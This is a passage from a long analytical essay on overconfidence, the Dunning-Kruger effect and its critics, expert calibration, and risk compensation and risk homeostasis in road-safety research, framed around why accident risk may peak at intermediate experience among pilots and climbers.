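None of these accident data measure pilots' confidence, so Craig's original explanation remains largely untested. Psychologists have directly studied whether beginners overestimate themselves, but that is a separate question. The causes of accidents provide some indirect evidence. Among 74 fatal business accidents with an established cause, Burgess and colleagues attributed 45% to a lack of skill, experience or knowledge of the aircraft's systems, and 26% to breaking the aviation rules. The most common violation was deliberately continuing into cloud or poor visibility without a current instrument qualification.

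This looks like overconfidence, but we would also expect it from someone determined to get to a meeting. Many of these pilots had far more than 350 hours, so any overconfidence was not confined to the killing zone.

Part of the peak may come from differences in who is counted at each level of experience. Some people get a licence and soon stop flying. If they remain in the records with 80 or 100 hours, they count as pilots but can no longer have accidents, which makes new pilots look safer than they are. The yearly accident rate would then appear to rise with experience because the pilots with more hours are the ones who kept flying.

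Among the most experienced pilots, risk could seem to fall because the riskier pilots have already dropped out, though crashes alone probably explain little of the fall. Even where risk peaks, only about one pilot in 100 has a serious accident each year. In Knecht's curve for pilots without an instrument rating, average risk then falls by more than half, and crashes could cause that drop only if they happened mostly to a small and very reckless group. Pilots who quit after a bad fright could have a larger effect. Pilots who earn an instrument rating also leave the unrated group, and they may have been its more diligent members.

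To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow a large group of students from their first lesson and keep track of those who quit. For each flight, they would record the pilot's hours so far, the weather and light, who was on board and whether an instructor had approved the flight. They would also need to test the pilots' skill in a simulator from time to time and ask them to rate their own skill.

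If supervision explains the peak, risk should jump at the date of the licence, whether the pilot gets it at 45 hours or at 90. If new privileges explain it, risk should rise with each new kind of flying, and the peak should disappear when researchers compare flights of the same kind. If overconfidence explains it, pilots who rate themselves well above their simulator scores should have more accidents than equally skilled pilots, even on the same kind of flight. If the later decline in risk is a survivor effect, the pilots who kept flying should show no decline in their own risk.

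Such a study would have to be very large. At the average rate for pilots without an instrument rating in Knecht's sample, 10,000 pilots would have only about 57 serious or fatal accidents a year. Researchers would probably have to study close calls as well, perhaps using the position signals that many aircraft now broadcast, which investigators already use after crashes.

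## Whether people judge their own ability better as they improve

Craig's explanation of the pilots' peak depends on confidence growing faster than ability. Psychologists have tested that idea directly, though mostly with quizzes and puzzles. They measure calibration, the match between a person's stated confidence and actual success rate. A well-calibrated person succeeds at about 70% of the tasks they give themselves a 70% chance of completing. If calibration improved steadily with skill, overconfidence would mainly affect beginners and would explain few of the deaths among experts.

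### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors covered by the word "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking too well of one's performance or chance of success. Overplacement is thinking too well of one's rank among others. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. When researchers ask people for a range they are 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile, the range contains the true figure less than half the time.

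Overestimation affects risk-taking most directly. A climber who puts the chance of a fatal fall at 1 in 2,000 when it is really 1 in 500 may attempt a route they would otherwise refuse. Overprecision matters too, since a diver who is too sure how long their air will last may carry too little in reserve. Overplacement matters less, because the danger of a route doesn't depend on how a climber compares with others, but it can mislead someone who expects to survive because most people do and they think they are better than most.

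People can overestimate their score while underestimating their rank, or do the reverse. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. On the hard quizzes, the students scored 0.71 on average but thought they had scored 1.50. On the easy ones, they scored 8.86 and thought they had scored 8.64. Errors about rank went the other way, as people tend to think they did worse than others on a hard task and better on an easy one.

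Moore and Healy explain this by supposing that people combine a vague impression of how they did with what they expected beforehand. In simplified form:

**estimated score = w × expected score + (1 − w) × apparent score**

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is vaguer. If w is 0.2, someone who expected to score 5 out of 10 but came away with the impression of having scored 1 will estimate 1.8. People know even less about how others did, so this person will guess that others scored closer to 5 and conclude that their own score was below average.

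Experts who move on to harder tasks are at risk of overestimating themselves, because people do this most on tasks that turn out harder than they expected. A climber also has to decide before setting out, with no impression of how the climb went to correct a mistaken expectation, so w in the formula is 1. Moore and Healy's students got full feedback after every quiz, but their errors did not steadily shrink over the 18 rounds.

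### The Dunning-Kruger effect

Many people believe that the least skilled overestimate themselves most because they don't know enough to see their own mistakes. This idea, the Dunning-Kruger effect, comes from experiments on Cornell students by two psychologists. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, first asked 65 students to rate jokes, and compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. The bottom quarter were at the 12th percentile on average, meaning that they did better than only about 12% of the group, but they put themselves at the 58th. Three further tests gave similar results:

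| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: actual percentile | Bottom quarter: self-rated ability | Top quarter: actual percentile | Top quarter: self-rated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (law-school questions) | 45 | 12 | 68 | 86 | 74 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 67 | 89 | 72 |
| Logic (card puzzles) | 140 | 13 | 55 | 90 | 76 |

The bottom quarter misjudged their scores as well as their rank. On the card puzzles, they thought they had solved 5.5 out of 10 on average, when they had solved 0.3.

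According to Kruger and Dunning, the best students underrated themselves for a different reason: they assumed everyone else had done well too. When the top quarter in grammar marked five classmates' tests, they raised their estimates of their own rank. The bottom quarter marked the tests less accurately and did not lower their own estimates.

The last experiment comes closest to showing whether gaining skill improves self-judgment. After the card puzzles, Kruger and Dunning gave a random half of the students a short lesson in solving them, then asked everyone to review their own answers. Students from the bottom quarter who had taken the lesson correctly identified whether they had been right or wrong on 9.3 of the 10 puzzles, compared with 3.5 for those who had not. They also lowered their estimates of their own scores from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8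 to 6.3.

This is good evidence that learning a subject helps people recognise their old mistakes. But the students were marking a test they had already taken, just after learning how to solve its problems. They might have been no better at predicting their scores on a harder test, which is closer to what a climber does when choosing next season's route.

Kruger and Dunning also expected people to see their limits more clearly where competence depends on physical skill. A bad golfer can see the ball land in the wrong place. Dangerous sports require both physical skill and judgment. A climber who can't hold on to a small ledge finds out at once, but one who misreads the weather may get home safely and never notice the mistake.

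### Regression to the mean

Critics replied that Kruger and Dunning's graph would look much the same even if unskilled people judged themselves as well as anyone else. They argued that two effects would be enough to produce it. People generally believe they are better than average, and people who are extreme on one measure tend to be less extreme on another that is only loosely related to it, which is called regression to the mean.

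Suppose that everyone has an equally vague idea of their rank. Their estimates start at the average, 50, and move only a fifth of the way towards their true percentile. Everyone then adds 15 points out of vanity. (These numbers are invented.)

| Quarter | Actual percentile | Estimate before vanity | Final estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 42.5 | 57.5 | +45 |
| Second | 37.5 | 47.5 | 62.5 | +25 |
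| Third | 62.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 | +5 |
| Top | 87.5 | 57.5 | 72.5 | −15 |

The bottom quarter misjudge themselves by three times as much as the top quarter, although everyone had equally good information and used it in the same way. Kruger and Dunning anticipated the objection about regression to the mean, and answered that regression would make the errors at the top and bottom equal in size. That is true of regression alone, but vanity makes the errors unequal because it adds to the overestimate at the bottom and cancels part of the underestimate at the top.

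Luck in the test makes the problem worse. Students who have a bad day can fall into the bottom quarter and look overconfident when they report their usual level. *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) avoids this by measuring people's skill on one set of trials and the errors in their self-estimates on another. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more, but almost entirely because their scores were lower. Differences in self-insight had a negligible effect.

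Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski proposed a better test in 2020. If less able people are worse at judging themselves, their self-estimates should be more scattered, and the line relating self-estimates to ability should curve. *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (Hiller, 2023) describes their results from 929 people who took an intelligence test. The correlation between intelligence and the size of the error was only −0.05, and the line was straight.

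Hiller thinks this result may come from how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted the answers. People placed themselves in one of 25 boxes, which the two researchers turned into IQs from 40 to 160 in equal steps. Box 20 became an IQ of 135, which only one person in a hundred reaches, but someone who ticks it probably means something like the 80th percentile, or an IQ of about 112. The objection was reasonable, but *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect*, a reply to Hiller, reports that the original data still don't support the effect when converted the way he recommended.

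The largest test came out the other way. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated the grammar and logic tests online with about 3,500 people each. They compared two models of how people estimate their scores. In both, people start with a belief about their own ability and update it according to which answers they think they got right, with some chance, ε, of being wrong about each answer. One model gives everybody the same ε. In the other, it falls as the score rises:

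**ε = ε₀ − α × (share of questions answered correctly)**

Here ε₀ is the error rate of someone who gets nothing right, and α is how much lower the rate is for someone with a perfect score. If α is above zero, better performers are better at spotting their own mistakes, as Kruger and Dunning claimed.

The second model fitted both tests better, and the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. But self-insight differed only modestly between low and high scorers. On the grammar test, the best-fitting ε fell from 0.45 for someone with no correct answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score. On the logic test, it fell from 0.50, which is no better than tossing a coin, to 0.35. Letting ε vary reduced the model's squared prediction error by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic.

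A study of 929 people could easily miss an effect this small, so the two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. More skilled people probably do judge their answers a little better, at least in grammar and logic, but most of the pattern in the famous graph comes from regression to the mean and general optimism. Gignac has since moved towards a similar view. The subtitle of *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect* (Gignac, 2024) calls the effect a "negligible influence on a limited segment of the population".

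### Confidence while learning

Most of these experiments compare skilled and unskilled people at one point in time. Sanchez and Dunning (2018), in *Overconfidence among beginners*, instead tracked volunteers as they learned to diagnose invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms that were helpful but not conclusive. The volunteers found out after every case whether they had been right, according to an article Dunning co-wrote, Hot Air's *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022).

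Complete beginners were not overconfident, but after only a few cases they formed theories, many of them wrong, about how to diagnose the diseases, and their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Later cases exposed faults in the theories. Confidence then levelled off while accuracy slowly improved, and later began to rise again.

This fits badly with the popular idea that people who know nothing are the most overconfident. Kruger and Dunning themselves noted that people need a minimum of knowledge before they can overrate it, and that hardly anybody overestimates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs. A researcher interviewed in Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* reports that the gap between confidence and knowledge of science is widest among people with intermediate knowledge.

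The pattern resembles Craig's account of private pilots but develops much faster. The volunteers' confidence rose sharply within a few cases, while pilots' yearly accident rate rises over hundreds of flight hours. Sanchez and Dunning found a slower version in surveys of financial literacy. Self-ratings climbed steeply among young adults, levelled off and rose again late in life, while actual knowledge grew slowly and steadily. These surveys compared people of different ages, so differences between generations could explain some of the pattern. None of the studies measured whether overconfident learners took greater risks.

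### Experts and their feedback

Some experts are very well calibrated. Weather forecasters are the standard example, and Jansen and colleagues mention them as an exception to people's generally poor self-assessment. In 1987, the psychologist Gideon Keren found that expert bridge players' estimates of their chance of making a contract closely matched how often they made it, while amateurs were overconfident.

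Doctors judge their own ability less accurately than forecasters and bridge players do. In 2006, Davis and colleagues reviewed 20 comparisons between doctors' ratings of their own competence and outside measures of it. In 13 of them, the ratings had little or no relation to the outside measures, or an inverse one. Part of the difference between the groups may come from what they were asked. Doctors rated their general competence, which is vaguer and so harder to judge accurately than the odds of a particular event, which forecasters and bridge players gave.

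In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, known for studying errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied the skilled intuitions of firefighters, examined why experts' intuitions are reliable in some fields and not in others. They agreed that reliable intuition requires an environment regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

Forecasting tomorrow's rain meets both conditions. Pressure and cloud patterns predict rain, and the forecaster knows within a day whether it fell. Over a year, she can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance.

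Thyroid surgery meets the first condition reasonably well, because anatomy is fairly regular, but it often fails the second. Surgeons see bleeding at once, but Duclos and colleagues waited at least six months after each operation before counting a complication as permanent. By then a surgeon has done many more operations, and a different doctor may be treating the patient. Surgeons could therefore operate for decades without learning how often they cause lasting harm, unless somebody collects the results.

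Feedback on rare disasters is even scarcer. The hypothetical expert in the first section who took on hard tasks would fail only once every two and a half years on average, and any failure might be fatal.

People may misjudge their own ability even when they get prompt, clear feedback. Tournament chess players have ratings that rise and fall with their results and predict how they will do against any rated opponent. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,388 of these players for *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*. The players had competed in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years, yet on average they claimed to be 89 points better than their rating. The abstract says this means they expected to outscore an equally rated opponent by 2:1, but the standard rating formula gives a ratio closer to 5:3.

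A rating can lag behind a player who is improving, so some of these claims might have been correct. But only 11.3% of the overconfident players reached the rating they claimed within a year, according to the abstract as quoted by Roberto (2025). Workplace Insight's *Accurate feedback doesn’t necessarily dent people’s overconfidence* reports that weaker players were the most overconfident and stronger players were more accurate. A rating based on many games depends less on luck than a quiz score does, so regression to the mean should explain less of this difference than it did in Kruger and Dunning's tests.

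The chess result doesn't contradict Kahneman and Klein, whose conditions concern judgments about the board rather than the player's own ability. A grandmaster may see at a glance which move is best and still believe that her rating is unfair. But a risk-taker has to judge both the situation and her own ability. Even people who know how good they are can predict their results badly. *Unskilled and optimistic* describes earlier research in which chess and poker players with this knowledge predicted their tournament scores before play began. They expected to do better than they did, and the weaker players were again further off.

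Experts may also fail to notice when they are wrong about a particular question. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, tested experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment on questions in their own fields, and asked how confident they were in each answer. The experts were less overconfident overall than non-experts, but they were at least as confident in their wrong answers as non-experts were in theirs. On resolution, a standard measure of how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, the experts did about as poorly as the non-experts.

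If this carries over to dangerous work, better average calibration may protect experts less than it seems to. A guide who is right about the weather 95 times out of 100, and 95% confident every time, is perfectly calibrated. But she feels no more doubt on the five days she is wrong than on the others, so she has no more reason to turn back on those days. However, quizzes are a poor guide to how people judge risk on a mountain, because a wrong answer has no consequences and nobody taking a quiz can stop halfway to check.

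### Knowing the odds and accepting them

A perfectly calibrated expert need not be cautious, because a person can know the odds of harm without being willing to give up much to improve them. Suppose a person takes a risk whenever its benefit, B, exceeds the expected harm, pH, where p is how likely they think the harm is and H is its size. They then accept any risk for which p is below B/H, so learning the true probability changes their decision only if B/H lies between that probability and their earlier estimate.

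Suppose several climbers believe a route carries a 1-in-2,000 chance of death, when the real chance is 1 in 500. A climber who accepts risks up to 1 in 1,000 will go, but would stay home if they knew the true risk. One who accepts up to 1 in 100 will go either way, and one who accepts no more than 1 in 5,000 will stay home either way. Better calibration therefore changes the decision only for climbers whose limit falls between the risk they believed and the true risk.

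Better self-knowledge can also make people bolder. Kruger and Dunning's lesson in card puzzles led the best students to raise their estimates of their own test rank from the 78th percentile to the 87th, which was closer to the truth. A skilled climber who turns back because she underrates herself would attempt more if she judged her ability better.

Risky behaviour is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that young people seem to make riskier choices than their elders but may simply be more willing to accept risk. The same could be true of the pilots who deliberately flew into cloud without a current instrument qualification.

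## Risk compensation and risk homeostasis after safety improvements

People who judge a risk correctly may still take less care when something makes them safer. Gibson and Crooks argued in 1938 that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn how quickly they could stop and would shorten their following distances to match.

Such adjustments use up some of a safety measure's benefit under risk compensation, and all of it under risk homeostasis. The amount lost is

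**share of benefit lost = 1 − (observed reduction in harm ÷ expected reduction in harm)**

where the expected reduction is what the measure would achieve if nobody changed their behaviour. The share is 0 if people don't compensate and 1 if they compensate fully. It is above 1 if the measure leaves them worse off than before.

Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, uses an equivalent formula to sort the results of road-safety research, and finds examples across the whole range:

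| Change | Expected | Observed | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory seat belts | Fewer deaths, in line with belt use | About as expected | About 0 |
| Faster acceleration when crossing a road | 0.50 seconds more margin | 0.13 seconds more | 0.74 |
| Anti-lock brakes on Munich taxis | Fewer crashes | No net change | About 1, by number of crashes |
| Painted pedestrian crossings | Fewer pedestrians hit | About twice as many hit per user | Above 1 |

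The acceleration figures come from an experiment on private roads. Drivers in a stationary car chose the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming one. In a car that accelerated faster, they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, using up 74% of the extra half-second that the faster acceleration gave them.

A five-year comparison of 400 painted and 400 unpainted crossings found twice the risk at the painted ones. If planners had expected paint to cut the risk by 20% (an invented figure), the share of the expected benefit lost would be 1 − (−100 ÷ 20), or 6, since a doubling is a reduction of −100%. Evans suspects that the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful. But planners did not choose which crossings to paint at random, and they may have chosen the more dangerous ones.

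Overestimating the benefit of a safety measure can make it look as if people compensated by taking more risks. Seat belts cut the chance that a driver or front-seat passenger dies in a crash by 40–50%, but a belt law can't cut deaths by that much, because some people already wear belts and others ignore the law. If belts prevent 45% of deaths and a law raises their use from 20% to 50%, deaths should fall by about 15%. The drop should be even smaller if the people who obey the law are careful drivers who rarely crash. Anyone who expected a 45% drop and saw 12% would wrongly conclude that drivers had offset most of the benefit by taking more risks.

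### Peltzman's economic argument

The American economist Sam Peltzman made the modern case for risk compensation in 1975. He studied the equipment that US regulators had required in cars since the mid-1960s, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), a literature review, describes Peltzman's model. In this model, drivers want both safety and "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and anything else they get from driving less carefully. More intensity raises their chance of death. Safety equipment makes that increase smaller, so drivers choose more intensity.

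Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unit of driving intensity adds 2 in 100,000 to a driver's yearly chance of death, and the driver chooses 10 units, for a risk of 20 in 100,000. New equipment halves the risk per unit, so the same driving would now carry a risk of 10 in 100,000. If the driver moves up to 14 units, the risk is 14 in 100,000, and 40% of the expected benefit is lost. At 20 units, all of it is lost. Peltzman's theory doesn't predict how much the driver will increase intensity, but it does predict more danger for pedestrians and cyclists, who face the more intense driving without any protection from the equipment.

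Using American data from 1947 to 1972, Peltzman compared road deaths after regulation with those he expected from earlier trends. He found no reduction in the overall death rate, a shift in deaths from drivers to pedestrians, and more accidents that damaged property. Under the theory, the benefit can be lost entirely but doesn't have to be.

Later work was less favourable to him. The injury researcher Leon Robertson reanalysed the data in 1977 and reported many errors. In 1984, Crandall and Graham extended the series to 1981 and accounted for more factors, such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. According to Vrolix, they found some evidence that more pedestrians and cyclists had been harmed, but the increase was far too small to offset the lives saved inside cars.

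Peltzman's theory allows any amount of compensation, so partial compensation can't refute it. It would count against the theory if drivers noticed that they were better protected, could gain by driving faster or less attentively, and still drove exactly as before.

### Wilde's feedback loop

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist in Canada, made the stronger claim. His theory of risk homeostasis, published in 1982, works like a thermostat:

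1. People compare the risk they perceive with the risk they are willing to accept, which depends on what they expect to gain and lose by being careful or careless.
2. If they perceive less risk than they accept, they drive faster, pay less attention, travel more or switch to a more dangerous form of transport. If they perceive more, they do the opposite, and may stay at home.
3. Everyone's actions over a year add up to the accident rate of the population.
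4. After a delay, that rate affects how much risk people perceive, and the adjustment begins again.

In *Target Risk 2*, Wilde argues that anti-lock brakes, airbags and seat-belt laws all fail to have their intended effect because they leave people's willingness to take risks unchanged. If he is right, a safety device can reduce accidents only until people get used to it, and a lasting improvement requires them to accept less risk. Wilde hoped to bring this about through incentives, such as rewards for drivers who don't crash.

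Wilde's favourite example is Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once and returned to their old rate within about a year. He argues that drivers thought the roads had become more dangerous, took great care, and relaxed when they learned otherwise. The episode is good evidence that people respond to the danger they perceive. But risk homeostasis is hardly needed to explain the return to the old rate, because driving on the right is no more dangerous than driving on the left once everyone is used to it.

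A lasting fall in the accident rate after a safety measure would refute risk homeostasis, provided the measure did not change how much risk people accept. But there is no agreed way to measure accepted risk separately from behaviour, so if accidents stay low, a defender of the theory can always say that people must have started to accept less risk.

Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor (*Risk homeostasis theory*) had 70 people drive a simulator twice, once behind cars doing 20–30 mph and once behind cars doing 30–40 mph. Overtaking faster cars takes longer and leaves less margin before oncoming traffic arrives, so crashes should have increased if drivers hadn't adapted. But behind the faster cars, drivers made fewer risky attempts to overtake and hit fewer other vehicles. The researchers present this overcompensation as the clearest support so far for homeostasis. They also concede that the theory allows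 short-term compensation to be exact, too small or too large, so that any result would have fitted.

Drivers also have less reason to overtake a car that is already going faster, which might explain the result without any concern for risk. Hoyes and colleagues reply that two people in a pilot study thought the faster traffic was more hazardous, but that is weak evidence. The drivers also went faster and followed more closely, which is the opposite of what risk homeostasis predicts.

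### The Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) keep a car's wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer and usually stops sooner on a slippery road. An analysis of German crash records predicted that fitting ABS to every car would prevent 10–15% of severe crashes, whereas risk homeostasis theory predicts that it would prevent none in the long run.

Aschenbrenner, Biehl and their colleagues tested this on a Munich taxi fleet while ABS was still rare. They randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without it and recorded accidents from 1981 to 1983. Random assignment helps because people who choose to buy ABS may differ from those who don't. For example, German insurers found more crashes among cars with ABS, but perhaps because riskier drivers bought them.

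The taxis with ABS had no fewer accidents than the others. Accounts differ on whether they had slightly more or about the same number, mostly because they describe the same result differently. Vrolix reports a slightly higher rate, but the difference was not statistically significant and could easily have been due to chance.

It is less clear whether ABS still reduced harm. Evans reports that some types of crash became rarer and others more common, and that the extra crashes were less severe than the ones ABS prevented. He therefore considers the compensation partial. But Vrolix reports that another year of accidents at the same company showed no difference in severity either, and the taxis with ABS had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

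It is also hard to distinguish partial from full compensation using accident counts. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, a 10% difference between two groups reaches two standard errors only when each group has about 700 crashes, which is a lot for part of one taxi fleet. The taxis could have kept a safety benefit too small to detect.

The observations of how people drove are stronger evidence that they compensated. Drivers with ABS went faster, took curves more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately, braked very hard more often and were more often in situations where somebody had to swerve or brake to avoid a collision. The researchers attributed the lost benefit partly to drivers who felt safer and paid less attention, and partly to drivers who overestimated what ABS could do. Only the first group was responding to a real gain in safety, while the second was mistaken about the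 system and could end up less safe than before.

A study of taxis on the route between Oslo and its airport found that drivers with ABS stayed 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for drivers without it. Results from ordinary cars are harder to interpret. American cars that gained ABS as standard equipment had fewer crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles, but their risk of crashes fatal to their own occupants rose by 24%. Peltzman's argument implies that harm to others should have increased. In a later American analysis, the only harmful effect that remained statistically significant was the increase in rollovers.

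Some apparent risk compensation has a mechanical cause. In one American study, cars with ABS were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead on wet roads but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops quickly is more likely to be hit if the car behind can't stop as quickly, even if the driver in front is careful.

### Seat-belt laws

Seat belts only help in a crash, so drivers who compensate for them by going faster should cause more crashes and injure more people outside the car. Many researchers have looked for this pattern in national statistics. After Britain made belts compulsory for front-seat occupants in 1983, Harvey and Durbin found that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They were cautious about the cause, since something other than the law might have changed at the same time.

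The economists William Evans and John Graham compared all 50 American states from 1975 to 1987. They found that seat-belt laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8%, roughly what engineers had predicted, and they rejected risk homeostasis. But Vrolix reports that in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for another reason, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. This is an odd pattern for risk compensation to produce, because weak enforcement presumably persuaded fewer people to buckle up. If belts made drivers careless, the increases should have been largest where enforcement was strict.

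Experiments avoid some of these problems by observing drivers directly. Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts and found that drivers sped up when they put on a belt after first driving without one. Janssen had Dutch drivers travel 105 km of motorway. Those who didn't normally wear a belt drove faster when he made them wear one, and in a follow-up, new wearers showed signs of driving faster and following more closely.

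Other studies found no such effect. Evans cites a test-track study in which drivers did not systematically change speed when they put on or took off a belt, and field studies in which drivers forced by law to wear belts behaved like non-wearers. Observers in Newfoundland also saw no change in risky driving after a belt law, according to Wilde, Robertson and Pless (2002). Their paper, *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, is a debate in which Wilde argued for the theory and the other two against it.

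Evans concludes that the share of the safety benefit lost after belt laws lies between −0.2 and 0.1. A negative share means drivers became more careful, perhaps because fastening a belt reminds them that they might crash. This range looks too narrow given the Dutch experiment and the pedestrian figures. Still, deaths among car occupants fell, which is hard to reconcile with a complete loss of the benefit, and the evidence for any loss is much less consistent than for ABS.

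### Helmets

Cycle helmets, like seat belts, protect people in a crash but don't make a crash less likely. In a French trial, Messiah and colleagues filmed 587 cyclists and found that men rode 2.4 km/h faster with a helmet, while women's speed did not change. They judged the increase too small to cancel the helmet's protection. In a Norwegian experiment, people who usually wore helmets rode more slowly without one, but wearing one made no clear difference to the speed of people who usually didn't. This may be because people need to get used to protection before they rely on it.

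A much-publicised laboratory experiment by Gamble and Walker is weaker evidence. They gave 80 adults either a helmet or a baseball cap, on the pretext of mounting a camera, and asked them to inflate a balloon on a computer screen without bursting it. Those in helmets inflated it further. But the helmet gave no protection in this task, so they were not taking more risk because they were safer. If the result is sound, protective equipment may make people bolder in general, which is a different effect from risk compensation and arguably more worrying.

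### The case against homeostasis

O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, criticize the thermostat analogy. A thermostat sends a signal to the furnace, but they see no signal that would lead millions of separate drivers to take a little more risk whenever the national accident rate falls. Robertson and Pless add that crashes are too rare for drivers to learn the odds from experience. Wilde answers that the accident rate shapes people's perception of risk, partly through the mass media. It is hard to believe that news reports could keep a national accident rate constant, though they may well affect how dangerous driving feels.

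Wilde's critics also point out that US deaths of car occupants per kilometre driven fell by nearly two thirds from 1964 to 1990. Robertson and Pless attribute 90% of this fall to changes in vehicles. Wilde replies that the right measure is deaths per head of population. By his figures, this rate had no clear trend between 1927 and 1987, even though deaths per kilometre fell to about a ninth of their 1927 level. If so, Americans in 1987 drove about nine times as far per person as in 1927 for the same yearly risk of death.

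Wilde has a point about the denominator. Someone who uses a safer car to drive further gives up some of the added safety, and deaths per kilometre would not show it. But people also drove more because cars became cheaper and more common, so a flat rate over 60 years could be the result of unrelated trends that happened to cancel out.

O'Neill and Williams report that the rate per head fell by 26% from 1966 to 1987 and by another 18% afterwards, or about 39% in all. That period is more relevant for testing safety equipment because federal rules for cars date from the mid-1960s. Wilde could still say that Americans came to accept less risk, but then his theory would no longer predict anything about the equipment.

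Evans objects that people react to safety measures in too many different ways for one law of behaviour. Drivers sometimes cancel the whole benefit of a measure, sometimes keep most of it, and sometimes make things worse. He dislikes even the term "risk compensation", because it assumes a cause before anyone has established one. Robertson and Pless note that drivers don't stop wearing belts once their cars have airbags, as might be expected if they were aiming for constant risk.

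Risk homeostasis as a general law fits this evidence poorly. The evidence does not rule out partial compensation, and even O'Neill and Williams call it foolish to think that people never adjust their behaviour to the risks they perceive.

### When people use up the margin

In 2000, the road-safety researcher James Hedlund proposed four questions for judging whether people will compensate for a safety improvement: whether they notice it, whether it affects them, whether they have a reason to behave differently, and whether they are free to do so. If the answer to any of these is no, compensation is unlikely. For example, drivers are unlikely to compensate for steel beams inside car doors, because most don't know the beams are there.

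This helps explain why ABS seems to prompt more compensation than airbags do. A driver notices better brakes on every journey and can use them to arrive sooner, but doesn't notice an airbag until it inflates. A driver with an airbag also still has reasons to avoid a crash, such as the cost of a new car. The evidence on airbags is mixed, though. Vrolix describes several studies in which insurance claims for injury rose after car makers introduced airbags, while O'Neill and Williams cite others that found significantly fewer driver deaths. Both findings could be true if airbags save lives in serious crashes but drivers have more minor ones.

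People often use up only part of the extra margin that a safety improvement gives them. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than drivers without them, but they still had more grip in reserve.

Drivers may also respond to a safety improvement by relaxing instead of driving faster. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance behind the one in front, which leaves the driver with less to do. In one simulator study, drivers using it kept the same speeds and distances as before, yet four out of 12 hit the car ahead when the system failed. On a test track, Rudin-Brown and Parker asked 18 drivers to brake when they saw the brake lights of the car in front. With cruise control on, they reacted within a safe time about a third less often. These studies were small and tested early systems, but they show why measuring speed alone can miss compensation, since drivers can become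 less attentive without any visible change in how the car moves.

### If skill worked like safety equipment

Skill fits Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation better than most equipment does. Climbers notice that they are improving and can use the improvement to go faster or attempt better routes. People also compensate most for changes that make accidents less likely rather than less severe, and skill is such a change. Freedom to adjust varies more, since a recreational climber has much more of it than a pilot who flies an employer's schedule.

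Even a perfectly rational person who became more skilled at an unchanged task would take less care, losing some of the safety benefit. Under the first section's formula for the best level of care, a tenfold gain in skill cuts the chance of failure by 68%, rather than the 90% expected if care stayed the same. About 24% of the potential reduction is therefore lost (1 − 68 ÷ 90).

Over a whole year, the share lost can also include the effect of harder or more frequent tasks. Proportionate caution then means a share no higher than 1. For the first section's invented expert on hard tasks, skill alone would have cut expected failures by 0.09 a year, but they rose by 0.3, so the share lost is 1 − (−0.3 ÷ 0.09), or about 4.3.

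Homeostasis can't explain a result like that. If experts accepted the same risk they did as novices and judged it correctly, their yearly risk would return to 0.1 but not exceed it. An expert whose yearly risk is higher than a novice's must either misjudge the danger or accept more of it, whether because of a change in attitude or greater rewards. Partial compensation can't explain the result either, since by definition it leaves people safer than they were.

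Safety equipment is only partly comparable to skill. New brakes can be fitted in a day, but skill develops over years in which people may also learn about dangers they hadn't known existed. Better climbers may therefore perceive more risk on a route than they did as beginners. Equipment studies also mostly record how people make ordinary journeys, and driving to work faster is only loosely comparable to climbing a harder mountain.

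One of the few studies of highly skilled drivers found that holders of American amateur racing licences had higher crash rates on public roads than similar drivers without a racing licence. Skill may have made them reckless, but Evans points out that reckless drivers may be more likely to take up racing, and that they might have crashed even more without the skill. Courses for drivers and skiers offer a better test, because researchers can compare people who have just gained a skill with similar people who haven't.

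## Driver training, avalanche courses and the terrain people then choose

*On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers* (Williams and O'Neill, 1974) found that racing drivers crashed more often on public roads than similar drivers. It compared holders of national competition licences from the Sports Car Club of America in three American states with other drivers of the same age and sex. In each state, the racers also had more speeding tickets, other moving violations and non-moving violations.

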